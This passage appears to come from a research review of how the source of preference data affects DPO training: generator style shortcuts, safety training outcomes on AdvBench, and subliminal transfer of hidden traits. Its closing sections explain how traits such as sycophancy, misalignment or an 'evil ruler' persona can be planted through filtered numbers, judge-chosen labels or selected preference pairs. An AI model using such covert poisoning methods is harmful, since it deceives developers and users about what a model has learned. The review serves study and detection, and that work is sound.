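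The same protection applies to cross-model pairs when one generator writes both responses. This is a reason to take both responses from one source, though that source need not be the trained model. Lee and colleagues compared two datasets that partly test whether the shortcut matters. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both responses, so there was no generator gap. In the other, s1-7B's response was always preferred to s1-3B's. DPO helped about equally with both, so any shortcut in the s1 pairs didn't cancel out their benefit. But the DeepSeek solutions were also much better, so the comparison doesn't show whether a shortcut made the s1 pairs less effective.

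The gap returns when the two responses in a pair come from different sources and a fixed rule always prefers one source. Such a gap may explain why LLaMA-3.2 did much worse in Huang and Goyal's experiment when a rule always preferred Gemma's responses to Mistral's than when a reward model chose between them.

### Pooling many generators

If the generators change from pair to pair, the formula uses the average gap:

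$$\overline{\text{Acc}}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_f(\text{chosen writer}_i) - p_f(\text{rejected writer}_i)\big]\Big|$$

Here *i* indexes the pairs and *p_f* is a generator's rate of using the feature. Suppose the pairs with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 are mixed with an equal number in which the response from a model that uses lists 30% of the time is preferred to the response from one that uses them 80% of the time. The gaps of 0.7 and −0.5 average 0.1, and the rule's accuracy drops from 85% to 55%.

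The average gap vanishes only if the labeller judges solely by qualities the developer wants, such as accuracy, and those qualities are unrelated to the style feature across the pool. The second condition often fails, for instance when stronger models write longer answers. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for future work.

*Style over Substance* (2026) shows that much of the shortcut can remain when preference data pools text from several systems. The data consists of human preferences between descriptions of emotions, written by what appear to be seven systems. A simple text classifier identified which system wrote a description with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% by chance. A rule based only on which systems usually win agreed with the human label on 66% of pairs. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since a system can win often because it writes better descriptions.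 But when humans preferred the description from the system that usually loses, judge models trained on this data still chose the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time.

The formula also considers only one feature at a time, but a large network can combine features to recognise each generator, then learn which generators tend to win. Pooling makes this shortcut harder to learn, so the network may learn to judge quality instead if that is easier.

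### Single pairs against judged data

Curci and colleagues tested the idea on the preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model that had been through SFT but no preference training. Many models wrote the original responses, and a judge model ranked them. Curci and colleagues made new versions of the dataset that kept the prompts but replaced every response with one from a fixed pair of models, and they always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. They trained with the same length-normalised loss as Geng and colleagues, which weakens any shortcut based on length.

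Training on the judged data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and maths by 4.80 points, while training on the five single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14. The table also gives the average change for four other models (Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen1.5-4B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned) on seven tests.

| Preference data | Pairs with longer chosen response | Median length difference (characters) | OLMo2-1B-SFT | Four other models |
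|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, judged | 55% | 64 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

Length can't be the main problem, because the two OLMo pairs have almost no length difference yet were among the worst for OLMo2-1B-SFT, while the Qwen3 pairs have a large one and were the best of the five. The OLMo results may have a simpler explanation. The rejected responses came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a further-trained version of OLMo2-1B-SFT, so DPO was pushing the model away from what are probably improved versions of its own answers.

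According to Ettinger and colleagues, preference pairs labelled by a judge or by model size tend to favour longer responses, and models trained on them become wordier. For the chat and multi-turn data of the non-reasoning Olmo 3, they kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

#### Signs of a shortcut

Curci and colleagues attribute the poor results to style, based partly on reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Reward accuracy was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the judged data, even though the resulting models did worse on the tests. The researchers call this reward hacking and argue that the extra accuracy must come from style, because the prompts and the underlying difference in quality were the same.

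But the difference in quality was not the same, because all the responses had changed. It may be easier to tell a 32B model's answers from a 0.6B model's than to tell the best of several good answers from another. Judges also make mistakes that no model can predict reliably, so judged data should give lower reward accuracy even without a shortcut.

The second kind of evidence comes from classifiers that use only formatting. Curci and colleagues recorded 11 features of answers to GSM8K's school maths problems, including bold text, bulleted lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols, but not length. They trained a logistic regression on these features to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, so chance is 50%. The AUROC was 83% for one of the OLMo pairs and 100% for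 another pair picked as an extreme case.

This proves that a strong shortcut was available in those two datasets, at least for maths, but not that the trained models used it. There is no matching figure for the judged data. Some of the markers could also be part of a good answer. Curci and colleagues reply that a marker the task required would appear in both responses, but a weak model may leave it out because it follows instructions badly.

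They considered removing the style features directly but thought it impractical for such a varied dataset. One could try having a third model rewrite both responses in every pair, as in the *Preference Leakage* experiment, although the rewriting might also correct some of the mistakes.

### Nine generators and no judge

Curci and colleagues instead tested whether more generators would help without a judge. They ranked nine models by their scores on IFEval (following precise instructions), GSM8K (math) and MBPP (coding), then divided them into three tiers. For each pair, they took responses from two different tiers and always labeled the one from the higher tier as preferred. They also tried a smaller mixture of seven generators from the earlier single pairs. The table gives the average change on the seven tests.

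| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Best single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

With nine generators, three of the four models improved more than they did with the average single pair. The gains were concentrated in IFEval. Qwen1.5-4B rose by 9.1 points on that benchmark but fell by 3.1 on GSM8K and 2.7 on MBPP. For two of the four models, the best single pair did better than using all nine generators.

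The seven-generator mixture tests diversity more cleanly than the nine-generator one because it mostly recombines models already used in single pairs. It beat the average single pair by only about 0.2 points overall and never beat the best one. The nine-generator mixture brought in different models, ranked partly by IFEval, so its gains on IFEval may come from a larger difference in instruction-following between the chosen and rejected responses.

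Neither mixture meets the assumption behind the pooling formula, because the label depends on which model wrote a response rather than on the response itself. In the seven-generator data, each model's responses were either always chosen or always rejected. In the nine-generator data, only the middle tier's responses were chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, and every pair included at least one of the six models in the top and bottom tiers. A trained model that could recognise those six could predict every label.

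Mistral-7B was one of the middle-tier generators, so about 22% of its training pairs combined one of its own responses with one from another model. This gave it no visible advantage, though it gained little from any of the datasets.

A pool of generators and a judge aren't always enough either. Ettinger and colleagues updated the OLMo 2 data recipe with a better judge and newer generators, but the results were similar to those from the old dataset or worse. They suspect that nearly all the new generators were so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Performance improved once they included responses from weaker models for every prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one. That probably strengthens the link between generator and label again, since the weaker models' responses will usually be rejected.

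### Why other single pairs worked

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained on responses from a single pair of small Qwen 2.5 models and matched the performance of training on judged responses from multiple models. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

The main comparison in Curci and colleagues' study changes both the generators and the labeller, so it can't separate their effects. Averaged over the four models in the last table, the change was 0.4 points with single pairs, 1.0 with nine generators and 2.5 with judged data. Switching to nine generators closed less than a third of the gap between single pairs and judged data, and the judge may account for much of the rest. A run with a single pair of generators and labels from a judge would help separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

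Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4o's labels on their own data, and they worked about as well as the size rule's. The two sets of labels disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs, so GPT-4o's labels should have helped if a perfect link between generator and label had been seriously hurting training. GPT-4o's labels also introduced their own bias, since the model trained on them wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval.

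Geng and colleagues reported large gains for 7B and 8B models that had only been through SFT. Most of the models in the newer study had been trained further, which might explain why they gained little from single pairs, but not why they gained more from judged data. Further training also can't explain the result for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which had only been through SFT, though that model is much smaller than the ones Geng and colleagues used. Nobody has trained the same model on both studies' pairs.

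AlpacaEval accounts for about a third of the total improvement that Geng and colleagues measured for Tülu, and the newer study includes no open-ended chat test. This difference in tests isn't the whole explanation, though. Geng and colleagues' single pair raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT by an average of 6.1 points on versions of the four tests used for OLMo2-1B-SFT, compared with 7.0 for the judged OLMo 2 data.

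Curci and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, and Geng and colleagues describe using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, in at least some of their experiments. These settings are nearly the same, so temperature probably doesn't explain the conflict. But low temperature may make the shortcut stronger in both studies. If one generator starts a list with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the presence of a list predicts the label with 60% accuracy. At a temperature of 0.2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the accuracy rises to 88%.

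Curci and colleagues discarded responses that reached the length limit. Geng and colleagues apparently kept them, so a model trained on their pairs could learn to avoid the runaway repetition described earlier. In most of the newer pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one.

**Amount of training.** Geng and colleagues used batches of 32 pairs and datasets of 100,000 or more, which means at least 3,000 updates. Curci and colleagues made 1,000 updates with batches of 128. They found that learning rates that worked well for the judged data often badly damaged models trained on single pairs, so they extended the search to much lower rates. They take this sensitivity as further evidence of a shortcut. It could also mean that their chosen settings changed the models too little to produce large gains.

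#### Does the data have to suit the model?

Curci and colleagues also tested whether single pairs failed because the prompts had been collected for a different model. They used OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was designed for, and single pairs still failed, so unsuitable prompts are an unlikely cause.

The test is weaker evidence about whether the responses have to suit the trained model, because it replaced both the responses and the labels in the judged data. The original responses may have suited OLMo2-1B-SFT better than the new ones. Geng and colleagues describe the OLMo 2 preference data as built in almost the same way as Tülu 3's, which included responses from the trained model's own checkpoint.

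A close match between the judged responses and the trained model seems to explain little of the judged data's advantage. If the responses had especially suited OLMo2-1B-SFT, other models should have gained much less from them. On the same four tests, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points, Qwen1.5-4B 4.4, Aya-23-8B 4.1 and Gemma-2-2B 4.0.

#### The same generators, a different result

In the newer study, training on preference pairs that favored Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's changed the trained models' scores by less than a point on average. But when Ettinger and colleagues used the same two generators for a development version of the 7B Olmo 3 reasoning model, its average over ten tests rose from 70.3 to 72.9.

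For Olmo 3, the two generators wrote out their reasoning, whereas Curci and colleagues had turned reasoning off. Long reasoning gives the larger model more room to show better methods, so the useful difference between the responses may have been larger relative to differences in style. Olmo still became worse at following precise instructions, and in the newer study, single pairs also did worst relative to judged data on IFEval. A learned habit of formatting or length would hurt scores most on that benchmark, because many of its prompts demand a particular format or length.

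## Safety training and the transfer of hidden traits

A model that learns a generator's style instead of what makes a response good may lose a few points on a benchmark, but in safety training it may keep answering harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues found that the source of the preference pairs barely changed average scores on general tests but greatly affected safety.

The experiments started from six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7B or 8B parameters. Each model first had SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose responses come from three Alpaca-based models. Preference pairs were then built from 10,000 prompts in seven ways, and DPO was run on each set.

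With UltraFeedback prompts, every model's average over five multiple-choice tests stayed within 2 points of its average with the original pairs, though some individual scores moved more. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 trained on pairs in which GPT-4o's response was preferred to its own, it scored 37 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 47 with the original pairs, and 50 on TruthfulQA, compared with 39. All six models scored 4 to 11 points higher on TruthfulQA with the GPT-4o pairs than with self-generated ones.

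The 10,000 safety prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF. The test used the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, such as one asking for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, so a lower number is safer.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
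|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| A larger model's over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best and worst from all 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
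| Dataset's own pairs, labelled by people | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, and did so again with prompts from Anthropic-HH. With only 100 test prompts, the gap between 16% and 56% for Llama-3.1 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 16% and 26% could be. For Mistral v0.1, the four best sources are within three answers of each other. The results don't include the models' scores before DPO, so it's unclear whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the safest models also refuse harmless requests.

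A second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, ranks the sources differently. By this measure, pairs from all 11 models tied with self-generated pairs for Llama-3.1 and beat them for the other five models. The average attack success rate was 36% with pairs from all 11 models and 54% with self-generated pairs. Keyword matching misses refusals in unusual words, such as "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform", so GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate. The three sources in which the preferred response always came from outside and the rejected one from the model itself had the worst averages by both measures.

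### A mismatched model or mixed sources

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. But the three worst sources all consist of mixed-source pairs, in which the trained model wrote the rejected response and the chosen one came from elsewhere. In none of the seven sources did a single outside model write both responses. The closest is the dataset's own pairs, which Alpaca-based models wrote. Although the trained model wrote none of these responses, they gave an average rate of 26%, about half that of the mixed-source pairs.

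The pairs in the first row keep the dataset's chosen responses but replace its rejected responses with the trained model's own. This change raised the attack success rate for Llama-3.1 from 27% to 64%. Including more of the model's own text made it much less safe, which is hard to explain if the main problem is a mismatch between the data and the model.

The labels may be a better explanation. People compared the two responses in each pair of the dataset, but nobody compared the chosen responses with the trained model's own. After safety SFT, the model may have refused many of the prompts. Always labelling its response as rejected would then train it to refuse less, sometimes in favour of an answer that people had only preferred to a worse one.

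GPT-4o presumably refused most harmful requests, so pairs with its responses are less likely to have wrong labels, but they could still do harm. If a model usually refuses and sometimes complies, training it to prefer GPT-4o's refusal to its own could make it more likely to comply. Results for the same pairs labelled by a reward model would help show whether the labelling rule is the cause, but Wang and colleagues' full table of results omits them.

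The comparison with the two pools is better evidence for self-generated pairs, because a reward model picked the best and worst responses in all three cases. However, most pairs from a pool combine responses from two sources, so this comparison can't separate the effect of using the trained model's own responses from the effect of using a single source. Razin and colleagues found that self-generated pairs can also make a model less safe when the two responses are too similar. Taking the best and worst of several responses, as Wang and colleagues did, probably produces more distinct pairs.

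### Separability and the failed controls

Wang and colleagues attribute the unsafe results to a shortcut like the one in the previous section. When GPT-4o's response was always the preferred one in a pair, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while with self-generated pairs it stayed fairly high and declined slowly. A linear classifier trained to tell chosen from rejected responses scored nearly all of GPT-4o's responses close to 1 and nearly all of the trained model's close to 0. For self-generated pairs, the scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped much more.

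They then compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate across models and datasets, and found that attacks succeeded least often at a middle level of separability. They suggest that models learn style from pairs that are very easy to separate, while pairs that are very hard to separate contain too little consistent information about safety. But the writers and the labeller varied along with separability, so any of the three could explain the result. A cleaner test would use pairs from the same writers and vary only separability. The "sweet spot" also has no predetermined value, so developers can't use it as a threshold for accepting or rejecting a new dataset.

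Three attempts to remove the shortcut failed. They used the pairs in which the dataset's response is preferred to the model's own, and started from an attack success rate of 51%.

- **Length:** matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%.
- **Format:** deleting stray speaker labels, list symbols and similar marks gave 60%.
- **Relevance:** keeping only pairs whose two responses GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

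On 100 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 7 points, so even the rise to 60% could be due to chance. Other stylistic cues, such as word choice, also remain. But the failures also fit the explanation that the harm came from training models away from their own refusals rather than from a style shortcut.

### Self-generated safety data for reasoning models

More recent studies of who should write safety data train models by imitation instead of on preference pairs. They often focus on reasoning models, which can become less safe as reinforcement learning improves their reasoning. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own safety examples. They steer it towards refusing, filter its responses with a safety classifier, and fine-tune it on those that pass.

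Their case for this is that it changes the model as little as possible. Let π be the model's distribution over responses to a prompt, *S* the set of responses that the filter accepts, and π_S the model's distribution restricted to that set. For any other source *q* that writes only acceptable responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_S) + \log\frac{1}{\pi(S)}$$

The last term is the same for every source, so the model's own accepted responses give the smallest possible divergence. If the model answers acceptably a quarter of the time, that minimum is log 4, or about 1.39, and the divergence is larger with a teacher that has different response patterns. The lower divergence is a good reason to expect self-generated data to damage reasoning less, but the formula doesn't measure how well the finished model resists attacks. Steering also moves the examples away from π_S,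 and Lee, Park and colleagues bound how far. On Qwen3-0.6B, their method produced a safer model than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning and in about a seventh of the time.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares three sources of supervision on five model configurations. Demonstrations from an outside teacher gave the worst average scores for both safety and reasoning, and ThinkSafe's self-generated demonstrations did better. In the best method, the model wrote fresh responses during training while a copy of it, with extra information in its prompt, supplied target probabilities for each token. This method's average safety score was 4 points higher than ThinkSafe's, but the gain can't be credited to the fresh responses alone because the form of supervision also changed.

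The supervising model can differ from the one being trained. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, which had safety data in its pretraining, to supervise SmolLM2-1.7B, which had ordinary pretraining. It compared supervision on text written by SmolLM2 with supervision on text written by SafeLM, and found that the safety behaviour carried over when SmolLM2 wrote the text. Self-generated preference pairs with an outside labeller are similar, in that the trained model writes the responses and the labeller judges them.

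### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Matching the writer to the trained model may also have a cost. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual design:

1. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
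2. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student, starting from the same base model but without the system prompt, goes through SFT on 10,000 of the remaining responses.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat far more than it did before training. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this mainly happened when the teacher and student shared a base model. One of their results, quoted in the Stanford seminar slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026), is that training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano transferred traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5.

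Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, imitating a teacher that started from the same weights moves the student towards that teacher. A simplified version uses squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's, with δ small. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*δ. One gradient step with learning rate η then changes the student's weights by

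$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad \langle \Delta\theta,\,\delta\rangle \approx \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

To first order, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its *J* is different and this result is no longer guaranteed. The argument doesn't show that the student picks up any particular trait, because the student could move towards the teacher in other respects.

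The result does not apply when the unmodified model writes its own training text, because δ is then zero and the model has no extra trait to pass on. The risk comes from text written by a modified copy of that model, such as one that has been fine-tuned or given a special system prompt.

#### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. A Qwen student trained with one system prompt named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with a different one. The effect also seemed to depend on LoRA, a common way of training an adapter whose rank limits how many directions each weight matrix can change in. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

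Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that transfer depends on middle ranks. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Fully fine-tuned students needed orders of magnitude more data to acquire the trait.

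A shared base model also helped traits transfer but wasn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models that shared only some parts of their training. In the table, a student counts as affected if it is more likely to name the target animal than every control student is. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160M weights.

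| What teacher and student shared | Affected students | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither, and different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pairing produced more affected students than expected by chance. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. Among OLMo models with 1B weights, sharing the pretraining text led to slightly more transfer than sharing the initial weights, so initial weights aren't always the most important thing to share.

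All of these experiments used SFT on numbers, but ordinary text can carry a trait between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to pass on positive sentiment about Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin. Feng and colleagues report that such text keeps subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models can often find, so some of this transfer may be ordinary learning from hints that the filter missed.

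A student that writes its own training text can still pick up hidden traits if another model supervises it token by token. Tang, Anand and Paulo had students write their own text and learn from the probabilities of a teacher biased toward bears. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 combinations. In 13 of the 30, the outside teacher passed on the preference more strongly than a teacher built from the student's own base model. The on-policy safety methods above use this kind of supervision, so they could pass on a supervisor's other traits along with its refusals.

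### Hidden traits in preference pairs

In preference training, the labels alone can carry a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased Qwen2.5-7B write five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the model, acting as the judge, assigned a probability to each continuation with and without a system prompt about loving a certain animal. They labeled the continuation whose probability the prompt increased most as the chosen response and the one with the smallest increase as the rejected response.

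These are self-generated pairs from a model with no special preference, yet the student moved towards the judge's animal. The figures show how much the student's preference score shifted relative to a control. In the swapped runs, DPO used reversed labels and SFT trained on the rejected responses.

| Animal | DPO | DPO, swapped | SFT | SFT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
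| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | +1.0 | −0.3 |

DPO had the larger effect for cats and lions, but it also used up to 30,000 training pairs, while SFT used 10,000 examples. Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as one bit per pair, but the judge also decided which two of the five responses to use. There are 20 ways to pick an ordered pair from five, so each prompt could carry up to 4.3 bits.

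Most developers don't use a judge like this. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked a biased judge to read two responses and pick the one it preferred, the effect was weak or in the wrong direction. With a judge whose bias came only from its system prompt, reversing the labels produced a stronger preference for all three animals than using them as given.

#### Selecting pairs from an existing dataset

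A hidden trait doesn't require specially written responses either. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced logit-linear selection, which picks pairs from an ordinary preference dataset. A scoring model gives each pair the weight

$$w = \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p,s)}{P(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}$$

where *p* is the prompt, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses, and *s* is a system prompt describing the trait. A high weight means that the system prompt makes the scoring model favour the chosen response more than it otherwise would. The student then trains with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs and never sees the system prompt. Aden-Ali and colleagues used such subsets to make students reply in a language absent from the data or take on an "evil ruler" persona.

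Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain why this works. Suppose the log-probability of a response is roughly the inner product of one vector for the system prompt, φ(*s*), and another for the prompt and response, ψ(*p*, *r*). The weight then becomes

$$w \approx \big\langle \varphi(s)-\varphi(\varnothing),\; \psi(p,r^+)-\psi(p,r^-)\big\rangle$$

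where ∅ stands for an empty system prompt. Each pair points very slightly towards or away from the trait, and selection makes the small pushes add up. If the weights in a dataset of 740,000 pairs followed a bell curve centred on zero, the top 25,000 would have a combined push about 350 times as large as a typical random subset of that size. If different models also have similar ψ vectors, pairs selected with one model should affect another.

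In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used OLMo-2-1B to select 25,000 of 740,000 stored pairs for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for misalignment. Compared with training on random pairs, DPO on either set increased the intended trait in OLMo-2-1B and in four unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is direct evidence that traits can transfer across model families in preference training, and the transfer didn't depend on the trained model having written any of the responses.

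Hu and colleagues can sometimes detect the trait before training by searching for a system prompt that lowers the loss on the dataset, then reading it. On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method also found the animal in data that had barely affected Llama students, so a dataset may carry a trait even if a student trained on it shows no change. The method was less reliable on the selected preference pairs, where one recovered prompt for sycophancy only recommended a playful tone.

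Feng and colleagues also tested pairs in which a model wrote the chosen response with a biasing system prompt and the rejected one without it. Such pairs could arise in practice if a developer prompts a copy of the trained model to write better responses. The highest-scoring of these pairs produced stronger transfer than a random set of the same size.

Keeping the trained model close to its reference model did not prevent the hidden trait from transferring. Using 15,000 pairs selected from a stored dataset, Feng and colleagues saw no transfer with a small β in the DPO loss, and more transfer as they raised β, which holds the model closer to its reference.
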